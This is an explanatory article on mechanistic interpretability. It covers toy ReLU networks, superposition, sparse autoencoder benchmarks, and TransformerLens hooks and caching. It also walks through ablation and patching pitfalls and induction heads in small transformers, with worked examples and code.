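# Small ReLU networks and toy transformers as testbeds for finding features

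## Why researchers study very small networks

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude contain billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers also spend considerable effort on far smaller networks, called toy models, which a single machine can train quickly on simple tasks such as compressing a short list of numbers or adding hours on a clock face. Because the researchers set the task, they know beforehand which properties of the input matter and can check whether an interpretability method finds them.

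### The parts of a network

The simplest network in this literature is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer is a neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. Toy experiments usually use ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so a negative total becomes zero and a positive one passes through unchanged. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.2 detects whether the first input exceeds the second by more than 0.2. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 give an output of 0.1. If the inputs are swapped, the total is −0.5 and the output is zero.

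Training fixes a network's weights. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. Researchers treat the m activations of a layer with m neurons as a point, or vector, in an m-dimensional activation space.

Large language models are transformers, which contain MLPs along with other parts. A transformer's working state can be pictured as a table with one row for each token (a word or a piece of one). The embedding first fills each row with a learned vector for its token. Every layer then adds its output to the rows, and this running total is called the residual stream. If h is the table before a layer, the layer computes h′ = h + Attn(h) and then h′ + MLP(h′). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing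 of its own and the layers exchange information only through it.

An attention head copies material from one row of the table to another. It computes a query, a key and a value for each row, all linear functions of that row. The match between one row's query and another row's key determines how much of the second row's value goes into the first. Separate weights therefore determine which rows the head copies from and what it copies. An MLP layer is a small perceptron that processes each row separately, using the same weights for every row. At the end, an "unembedding" step turns a row into the output logits, which are scores for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

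A transformer with no layers shows how much each part contributes. It can only embed a token and unembed it again, so the most it can learn is which token is likely to come next given the current one, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Using any tokens before the current one requires an attention head.

### Features, directions and circuits

Much of the vocabulary for describing what activations represent comes from work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the vision network InceptionV1 and made three claims that they labelled speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space; weights connect features into circuits; and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They use "circuit" to mean a small part of the network's wiring that carries out a recognisable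 computation. In InceptionV1, for example, neurons that detect rough curves feed into neurons that detect curves more exactly, and the strong positive weights between them are arranged in the shape of the curve.

Many neurons respond to more than one feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues argue that no subtle common property unites the three. They call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network's wiring hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

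Directions offer a way round this. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a network represents "the noun is plural" along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "the text is French" along (−0.8, 0.6). If the first feature is active at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, the activations are 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2). Neither neuron's value means much alone, and the second neuron responds to both properties. But multiplying the activations entry by entry with (0.6, 0.8) and adding up gives back exactly 2, and the same operation with (−0.8, 0.6) gives back 1. Someone who knows the directions can read the features. The whole trouble is in finding the directions. (The example works so neatly because there are as many dimensions as features and the directions are at right angles; in superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and they cannot all be.)

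The assumption that features are directions whose contributions add up in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a good reason to expect it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Networks consist mostly of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, whereas recovering a feature stored nonlinearly would take additional layers. Experiments with language models support a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites work that found the strong version, that all concepts are directions, false for some models. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Most of the tools that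 researchers try out on toy models still rely on it.

Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues, in the superposition paper, consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, including "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network might discover that people have not. The third, which they loosely adopt, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues instead locate the feature inside the network, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and influences the behaviour connected with it. Toy experiments mostly avoid the dispute because the experimenter chooses the features when making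 the data. In these experiments, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents.

### The missing answer sheet

Researchers cannot specify in advance which features a large language model will have. Suppose a tool finds a direction in the model along which activations are large whenever the text is about bridges, and a researcher reads a few dozen of these passages and agrees that the label "bridges" fits. The model may still not use that direction when it processes text about bridges, and it may represent thousands of other features that the tool missed. Changing the activation and watching the output can show that the model does not use the direction, but it cannot reveal the missed features, because there is no list of the model's features to compare with the tool's results.

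Human judgement is also a weak check. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says that the inputs that most strongly activate a direction often suggest a plausible explanation, even when the direction was chosen arbitrarily. It describes a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the example sentences came from. A bad method can therefore also return features that look sensible.

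Researchers have ground truth when they know the true features or mechanism from how they made the data or the network, and they can check a method's answer against it. For example, researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are wide networks, to reconstruct activations from a few active units at a time, in the hope that each unit will match one feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of four designs on synthetic data with known features. Three of them explained 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. No one could have computed the second figure for a language model, because its true features are unknown. The exact percentages may not carry over to real networks, because the synthetic features were active independently of one another and real features often are not. But the results still show that good reconstruction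 does not establish that a method has found the right features.

Synthetic data cannot be used to check every measure of autoencoder quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) sets out to check five common measures against ground truth but can check only three. Of the other two, one needs real text and the other needs a real language model, for which the ground truth is not known.

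### Three things called toy models

Papers use "toy model" for three rather different set-ups, and an experimenter knows different things in each.

**Synthetic activations** are vectors that resemble a network's activations but come from a program the researcher writes, not from a trained network. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) draws n random directions d₁ to dₙ in an m-dimensional space, one for each feature. For each sample, the program activates feature i with probability pᵢ, gives each active feature a strength cᵢ, and computes the vector a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b, where b is constant. The standard version has n = 16,384 and m = 768, with about 34 features active at a time. It also imitates some of the structure of real concepts, so that a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

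Because a program generates the activations, the researcher knows the direction and strength of every feature. But the program also builds in the linear representation hypothesis, so the data can't show whether any real network's activations fit it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call their benchmark a lower-bound test. An autoencoder that fails under the conditions it was designed for is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

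In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues train a small network on synthetic lists of n numbers. Each number is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise falls between 0 and 1. The network learns to compress each list into m dimensions, fewer than n, and then reconstruct it. In their smallest example n is 5 and m is 2, so the direction the network assigns to each feature can be drawn in two dimensions. The experimenter knows the input features and the correct output, but training determines how the network arranges or uses those features, which is what the experiment is meant to find out.

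Someone who trains a network to add knows that it adds but may not know how. A researcher starts out knowing the network's method only if they wrote the weights by hand or compiled them from a program.

**Small language models** train on text, sometimes deliberately simple text, and differ from commercial models mainly in size. The models in the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues have at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and most have attention heads but no MLP layers. The researchers know the architecture, the training text and every weight, but no one can list the features that a model of English should have, so these models present the same difficulty as large ones.

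A person can follow the arithmetic in a very small network. A one-layer transformer without MLPs splits into a sum of separate paths from input to output. One path captures which token tends to follow which. Each attention head adds another path, which amounts to a table of patterns of the form "A … B, then C". If A appeared earlier and the current token is B, the head raises or lowers the score of C. Elhage and colleagues could read these tables from the weights, but they reported much less progress with MLP layers and called this a major weakness of their work.

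### What the small networks are for

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* compares small networks to fruit flies and *E. coli*, which taught biologists a great deal that they later applied to other species. It also warns that a field that develops its methods on toy models may end up with methods that work only on toy models, even though the field is motivated in large part by the safety of the most capable systems. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) likewise cautions that findings from toy models may not apply directly to large networks. How serious this objection is depends on the purpose of the experiment, and researchers have had four main purposes.

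The most modest reason to study a very small network is to show that something can happen, which takes only one clear case but doesn't establish how common it is. Elhage and colleagues claimed to have demonstrated superposition in simple ReLU networks, but wrote in the same passage that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A toy model can also suggest a mechanism to look for in large models, which was the stated aim of the 2021 work on small transformers, but only experiments on large models can confirm it. Researchers also use small networks to check tools against known features. Failure in such a test is strong evidence against a tool, but success is weaker evidence that it works, especially when the data closely match the tool's assumptions. The most ambitious use is to try to explain everything a network computes. Such an attempt has the best chance of succeeding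 on a small network, and if it fails there, the network's size can't be the reason.

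## Training a small network and recording its activations

Most toy experiments follow the same steps. The researcher chooses a task with known variables, trains a network on it from several random starting points, and records the activations on many inputs. They then search the recordings for a possible feature, change the activations to test whether the network uses it, and repeat the analysis on an untrained network. A task that needs only two neurons can illustrate these steps with numbers small enough to check by hand.

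### Choosing a task and training the network

The task is to find how far apart two numbers are: given x₁ and x₂, the network should output |x₁ − x₂|. The researcher can label every input with each variable that might matter, including the signed difference x₁ − x₂ and the absolute difference. During training, a program draws pairs of numbers, compares the network's output with the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this thousands of times. One solution that training can reach is:

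h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = h₁ + h₂

For any input, at most one of the two neurons is above zero, and its value is the gap between the numbers.

A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from. Researchers use several seeds because a task can have more than one solution. The two neurons might swap roles from one network to another. The mechanism can also differ. With three neurons and positive inputs, ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) + 2 × ReLU(x₂ − x₁) also equals |x₁ − x₂|. For the input (1, 4) it gives 1 − 4 + 6 = 3. A researcher who trained only one network couldn't tell whether its mechanism was typical of the task or an accident of that run. Some runs also fail. If a neuron's total is negative for every training input, its output is always zero and small changes to its weights make no difference, so training cannot make it active.

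### Hooks

A network in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, consists of modules. Researchers can attach a function, called a hook, to any module, and it runs whenever that module produces an output. Some values of interest arise in the middle of a calculation, where there is no separate module. Interpretability software therefore inserts a named identity module there, which passes on exactly what it receives and so leaves the network's output unchanged. A hook on this module can copy the value into a dictionary or return a different value for the rest of the network to use. If the hook returns nothing, the network continues with the original value.

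Suppose the two-neuron network has an identity module named "hidden" just after the ReLU. When the researcher runs the network on (3, 1), the hook copies (2, 0), and when the input is (1, 4), it copies (0, 3). The dictionary that holds these values is the activation cache.

TransformerLens' *The Hook System* warns that a hook that a researcher attaches by hand stays in place until they remove it. A forgotten hook that sets h₁ to zero will therefore silently alter every later experiment.

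### TransformerLens

The best-known software for this work is TransformerLens. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022, after leaving the AI company Anthropic, because he found the open-source tools for looking inside models frustrating. He modelled its main features on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool for running hooks on models too large for a single computer. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes that tool and calls the hooks "probes", which are unrelated to the linear probes described below.

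Its central function, `run_with_cache`, runs the model once and returns both the output and a dictionary of activations. Take addition on a clock face with 113 hours. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and each has three tokens: two numbers and an equals sign. If a one-layer transformer for this task has a residual stream 128 numbers wide, a researcher can record the stream before and after the layer for every possible input:

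```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(
    tokens,                                # (12769, 3)
    names_filter=["blocks.0.hook_in", "blocks.0.hook_out"],
)

cache["blocks.0.hook_in"].shape            # (12769, 3, 128)
cache["blocks.0.hook_out"].shape           # (12769, 3, 128)
```

The three numbers in each shape are the number of inputs, the number of token positions and the width of the residual stream. The library calls a transformer layer a "block" and numbers the blocks from zero. Without the `names_filter` argument, the function would save the activations at every hook point, including the queries, keys and values of each attention head. The filter can be one name, a list of names, or a function that accepts or rejects each name. The TransformerLens page *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the shapes at different hook points. Attention scores, for example, have the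 shape (input, head, position, position), because each head computes a score for every pair of positions.

Until 2026, the maintainers had to rewrite each new kind of model inside the library, in a class called HookedTransformer, and a mistake could make the copy behave differently from the original. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new interface, TransformerBridge, which keeps the original code from the model repository Hugging Face and adds hook points around it. It launched in April 2026 with support for about 9,000 models. HookedTransformer still works, but Larson, the library's main maintainer, intends to remove it in the next major version. Older papers and tutorials use HookedTransformer, where the two points in the code above are called `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_resid_post`.

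The change can also affect the recorded activations. By default, HookedTransformer rewrote a model's weights as it loaded them, for instance by merging the scaling step before a layer into the layer itself. This leaves the model's predictions the same but alters some of the intermediate activations. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, TransformerBridge rewrites the weights only on request, so repeating an old analysis with the new defaults may give different activations for the same prompt.

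For toy experiments, the TransformerLens function `boot_native` builds a small transformer with random weights from a list of settings and a seed. The underlying TransformerLens model has a setting that leaves out the MLP layers, which gives the attention-only design that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2021.

An activation cache can hold any of a model's activations, so that a researcher can examine them. Language models use a different cache, the key-value cache, to generate text faster. They produce one token at a time, and at each step their attention heads need the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The key-value cache stores only these, so that the model does not have to compute them again. In TransformerLens, the text generator uses a key-value cache by default. If the researcher also asks for an activation cache, the library runs the model once more over the finished text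 to make one.

### How large a cache becomes

It is practical to record all of a small network's activations. In the clock-face example, recording the residual stream at one point for every possible input produces 12,769 × 3 × 128 numbers, or about 4.9 million. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they take up about 20 MB.

For a language model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, recording one vector per layer for each of a million tokens produces 1,000,000 × 32 × 4,096 numbers. Even at 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up about 262 GB. This total leaves out the neurons inside the MLP layers and everything inside the attention heads, and a million tokens is a tiny sample of the text such a model can process.

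Researchers who study large models decide in advance which activations to keep. They can filter activations by name, save only those from the last token of each prompt, or compute a summary while the model runs. Elhage and colleagues used the last approach in Garcon to find the inputs that activated each MLP neuron most. Their hook kept a running list of each neuron's top ten inputs while up to millions of examples passed through the model. They estimated that sending back the full activations for each example would have been orders of magnitude slower.

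### Searching the cache for features

The simplest way to form a hypothesis about a neuron or a direction is to list the inputs that activate it most strongly. For h₁ in the two-neuron network, these are the inputs in which x₁ exceeds x₂ by the most, which correctly reflects what the neuron computes. But if x₂ always lies between 0 and 1 in the data while x₁ ranges up to 10, the top inputs will all have a large x₁, and "x₁ is large" will look like a good description of the neuron. The list also leaves out how the neuron behaves on inputs that activate it less strongly. With a toy task, the researcher can fix the first problem by choosing better data and avoid the second by plotting the activation for every input.

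Principal component analysis looks for structure in activations without using labels. The first component is the direction along which the recorded activations vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Researchers often keep only the first few components, which can discard information that the network's output depends on. For example, suppose the difference x₁ − x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The first component of the two-neuron network is then the direction h₁ − h₂, which accounts for 80% of the variance, and the second is h₁ + h₂, which accounts for the remaining 20%. The network's output is h₁ + h₂, so keeping the first component and replacing the second with its average would make the output 0.5 for every input.

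A researcher who already has a property in mind can train a linear probe to predict it from the cached activations. Training finds the weighted sum of activations that best matches the labels, without changing the network. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers inserted into a network's hidden layers. They say the method's main limitation is that a probe can show that information is present in a layer, but not whether or how the network uses it.

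The two-neuron network is an extreme case. A probe with weights 1 and −1 recovers the signed difference x₁ − x₂ perfectly, because h₁ − h₂ = x₁ − x₂ for every input. It gives 2 for (3, 1) and −3 for (1, 4), so its sign shows which number is larger, even though the network's output does not depend on that. A probe with weights 1 and 1 recovers the absolute difference perfectly too, so the two scores don't show which variable matters to the output.

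### Testing a feature by changing it

To find out what the network uses, the researcher has to change its activations. Ablation removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero, and activation patching replaces it with its value from another run. The table gives the results for the two inputs already in the cache.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), unchanged | 2 | 0 | 2 |
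| (1, 4), unchanged | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 1), h₁ set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 4), h₁ set to zero | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 1), both values from (1, 4) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 1), only h₁ from (1, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1), only h₂ from (1, 4) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Ablating h₁ makes the output wrong for (3, 1) but doesn't change it for (1, 4), because this neuron affects the output only when x₁ is the larger number. A researcher who had tested only inputs like (1, 4) would have concluded that the neuron does nothing. Patching both hidden values from the second run into the first changes the output from 2 to 3, because the output depends only on these two values.

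Patching can also show that the output depends on the absolute difference and not on the sign, which the probes could not establish. The input (1, 3) gives the hidden values (0, 2). If the researcher patches these into the run on (3, 1), the probe's output for the signed difference changes from 2 to −2, but the network's output is still 2. Patching in the values from (1, 4) instead changes the absolute difference to 3, and the network's output changes with it.

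#### States the network never reaches

In the last row of the table, only h₂ comes from the other run, and both neurons are above zero. No input can cause this, since x₁ and x₂ cannot each be larger than the other. The output of 5 therefore reflects the network's weights but not its behavior in normal use.

Such states can activate parts of a network that are otherwise inactive. Suppose the inputs always lie between 0 and 4, and the next layer has one more neuron, g = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 4). The inputs never differ by more than 4, so g is zero for every real input. But in the patched state (2, 3), g is 1. If g affected the output, the researcher might attribute to h₂ an effect that comes from a pathway no real input activates.

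Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this problem is very general. If the natural activations fill any shape other than a box with sides parallel to the axes, enough swaps of single coordinates between them will produce some points outside that shape. For example, suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), measured from the centre, gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. They also tested three methods that researchers use on language models, one of which relies on sparse autoencoders, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

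Leaving the natural distribution doesn't always matter. The hidden state (1, 1) is impossible in the two-neuron network, but its output is 2, the same as for the natural state (2, 0). Grant and colleagues call such changes harmless, at least for claims about the output, because the later weights cancel them out. They call a change "pernicious" only if it activates hidden pathways or alters behaviour in a way the experiment fails to detect. A harmless change can still mislead someone studying an individual neuron.

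#### What to put in place of an activation

Zero is a natural value for h₁ because h₁ is already zero for half of all inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice for most activations in a transformer. If a component outputs 10 for some inputs and 11 for the rest, later layers may rely on receiving at least 10. Setting the component to zero could then badly disrupt the model, even if the difference between 10 and 11 doesn't matter. Mean ablation instead sets the component to its average output, which is 10.5 if the two values are equally common. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the advantage is that this deletes only the information that varies between inputs.

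Replacing an activation with its mean can also cause problems. The mean of h₁ over the two cached runs is 1. Using this value in the run on (1, 4) gives the hidden state (1, 3), which is impossible, whereas setting h₁ to zero would give an ordinary state. The best replacement depends on the values the activation normally takes.

In resample ablation, the researcher instead takes the replacement from other inputs, repeats the run with each, and averages the effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that this is quite different from mean ablation, and the extra neuron g shows why. In the run on (1, 4), replacing h₁ with its two cached values, 2 and 0, makes g equal to 1 and 0, for an average effect of 0.5. Replacing h₁ with its mean makes g equal to 0. Other choices can also decide the result. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work in which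 the outcome depended on how the researchers measured the output and which set of inputs they took the replacements from. Since no choice is clearly right, it is sensible to repeat an experiment with a second kind of ablation, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does for its main results.

#### Patching in a transformer

In larger networks, patching has the advantage that the researcher can choose which information to change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The activations contain information about the landmark, the language of the sentence and the kind of fact it states. Ablating a component that carries any of this could spoil the answer. If the researcher instead copies activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", only the landmark differs. They can patch each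 layer in turn and see where the score for "Paris" rises and that for "Rome" falls. Copying from an Italian version of the sentence would show where the model stores the language.

The direction of copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish "denoising", which copies activations from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one, from "noising", which does the reverse. Suppose a component C works only if A and B both supply the correct value. Restoring just one of them in the bad run doesn't fix C, so denoising misses both. Noising finds them, because corrupting either one in the good run breaks C. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds both because restoring either is enough, while noising misses them because the other is still correct.

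When researchers ablate an important attention head in a real model, another head sometimes takes over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement from *The Hydra Effect* in which this backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. An experiment that removes one head at a time would then measure only the remaining 30%, making the head look much less important than it normally is.

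### Comparing with an untrained network

An interpretability method may find structure that has nothing to do with training. To check for this, researchers apply the same analysis to a network with the same architecture but random weights. With `boot_native`, they can use the original seed to rebuild the exact network that training started from.

Suppose the two neurons started as h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with weights unrelated to the task. For positive inputs, 2h₁ − 3h₂ equals x₁ − x₂. On the input (3, 1), the neurons have the values 7 and 4, and 14 − 12 = 2. A probe for the signed difference therefore scores perfectly before any training. A perfect score on the trained network is no evidence that the network learned to compute the difference, because the information was already in the input.

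The absolute difference, however, can be read by a probe only after training, by adding h₁ and h₂. In the untrained network, both neurons' totals before the ReLU are positive whenever the inputs are, so the ReLU has no effect and every weighted sum of the neurons is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. No such sum can equal the absolute difference, which grows as x₁ and x₂ move apart in either direction.

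Probe scores on trained and untrained networks differ less when the layer has more neurons. Several hundred random ReLU neurons bend in so many different places that a probe could combine their outputs to closely approximate |x₁ − x₂|. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the network learned this feature, unless the researcher also reports the same probe's score on the untrained network.

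## In-context learning in small transformers, from 2021

Language models can pick up a pattern from their prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations, for example, a model will often translate the next word correctly. Toy experiments have suggested two mechanisms for in-context learning. Researchers discovered induction heads in small transformers trained on text, and have since found them in language models of many sizes. Experiments on transformers trained on linear regression led researchers to claim that the network carries out gradient descent, the usual training procedure, while it processes the prompt. That claim remains unconfirmed for models trained on text.

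### From word pairs to skip-trigrams

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights of transformers with zero, one and two attention layers and no MLPs. With no layers, the model is the product W_U W_E of the unembedding and embedding matrices. This product is a table with one score for every pair of tokens, showing which tokens tend to follow which.

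One attention layer adds a term for each head, which separates into two more tables of token pairs:

- The query-key (QK) circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, determines how strongly the current token B attends to an earlier token A.
- The output-value (OV) circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, determines how much attending to A raises or lowers the score of each possible next token C.

W_QK combines the head's query and key weights, and W_OV combines its value and output weights. Together, the two circuits produce skip-trigrams, the "A … B, then C" patterns that Elhage and colleagues could read from the weights. In one, an earlier "Israel" and a current token "K" raise the score of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

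Splitting the pattern into two tables causes predictable mistakes. Suppose a head raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit makes "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". The head must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither table contains all three words.

Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity to copy tokens, by raising the score of the token they attend to. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table of token pairs has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of these models to knowing how to query a large database. They fully understand the algorithm, but nobody could hold all the contents in their head.

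### How two heads complete a pattern

A one-layer model can copy an earlier token only where general statistics make it a plausible next word. A two-layer model can use what followed the current token the last time it appeared. An example is the text "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs", with each word treated as one token and the full stop ignored. The table shows the information available at each position after the previous-token head in the first layer has copied each token to the next position.

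| Position | Token | Copied from the row before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | (nothing) |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs |
| 3 | smiled | Dursley |
| 4 | Mrs | smiled |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 4, it forms its query from the current token, "Mrs". It forms its keys from the copied information in the last column, so the matching key is at position 2. The head attends to that position, and its OV circuit copies the token there, raising the score of "Dursley". In general, the two heads complete A B … A with B.

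A single layer can't do this because its attention scores depend only on the two tokens being compared, and "Dursley" alone doesn't show that "Mrs" came before it. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head's keys. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies the mechanism in a transformer with two layers of one head each, trained on lists of items and labels.

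The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions. They also summarized the eigenvalues of each weight matrix for the heads they had identified, and the results suggested that the QK circuit matched identical tokens and the OV circuit copied.

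### A test for induction heads

Researchers can also use random tokens to test large models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and its output must raise that token's score. Because the sequence is random, a head can't pass just by copying words that are likely to come next in ordinary text.

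A typical version, described in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), uses a block of 50 random tokens followed by an identical block. If r₁ to r₅₀ are the tokens in the first block and r′₁ to r′₅₀ their copies, a head's induction score is the average attention from r′ᵢ to rᵢ₊₁, for i from 1 to 49. For one layer, the calculation takes a few lines:

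```python
block = torch.randint(100, vocab_size, (1, 50))
tokens = torch.cat([block, block], dim=1)            # (1, 100)

_, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
pattern = cache["blocks.1.attn.hook_pattern"][0]     # (heads, 100, 100)

now = torch.arange(50, 99)                           # second block
scores = pattern[:, now, now - 49].mean(dim=-1)      # one per head
```

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.869 and 0.978 for eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

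The attention score measures only where a head attends. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head with an attention score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. This head helped with translation, and they guessed that later layers process its output further. A low attention score also doesn't prove that a model can't copy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained with a penalty on this attention pattern, some of which still learned to repeat random tokens by reading the information from neighbouring positions.

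A high score also doesn't show how a head finds the right position. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first A to the second A, and the induction head then attends to the position after the first A. Even a head with the expected mechanism may do more than follow the simple rule. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing an induction head's attention scores with an idealised version of the rule. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost when he and his colleagues ablated the head. Allowing matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

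### Evidence from small and large models

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. A larger difference means the model benefits more from the text in between.

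The researchers followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the measure of in-context learning rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. (Reducing the loss by 0.4 multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.5.) Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. In one-layer models, no induction heads formed and in-context learning hardly improved.

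This timing is suggestive, but something else that changed in the same window might have produced the improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each key was a mixture of the keys for the current and previous tokens:

kⱼ′ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1, during training. A single layer can now form an induction head, because the key at "Dursley" contains information about "Mrs". One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a finished model could not have provided this evidence, because ablation shows only that the finished model needs a head, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

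Ablating attention heads provided the most direct evidence about fully trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to depend on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues considered the results for small models with MLPs only suggestive, because an MLP layer may use a head's output for some unrelated purpose, and removing the head can disrupt that layer. They did not ablate heads in their larger models, where doing so would have taken much more computation.

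Their evidence for large models was therefore mainly correlational, supplemented by some examples. One induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model could match lines of text by category. After "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shared a word. Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. Olsson and colleagues proposed that such heads perform a fuzzy kind of induction, matching similar items as well as identical ones. They also acknowledged that large models might form other two-layer circuits at the same time, which could together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

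Later researchers ablated heads in larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence for the role of induction heads in a synthetic task. But *Reading Without a Reader* found that ablating the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head could reduce copying at least as much as ablating the head itself, so attention heads may be only part of the mechanism.

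### Induction heads and function vectors

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt demonstrates a task with a few examples. This often requires more than copying. If a prompt lists ten words with their opposites and ends with "hot", the correct answer, "cold", may not appear in the prompt.

In 2023, two research groups proposed that certain attention heads represent the task as a vector, called a function vector. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the same task, then insert the average into a prompt with shuffled example answers. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head's output carries information about the task.

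Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models, the two groups had no heads in common, but the scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than about 90% of heads. Ablating induction heads might therefore damage few-shot learning only because some of them also carry function vectors. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads intact, then did the reverse.

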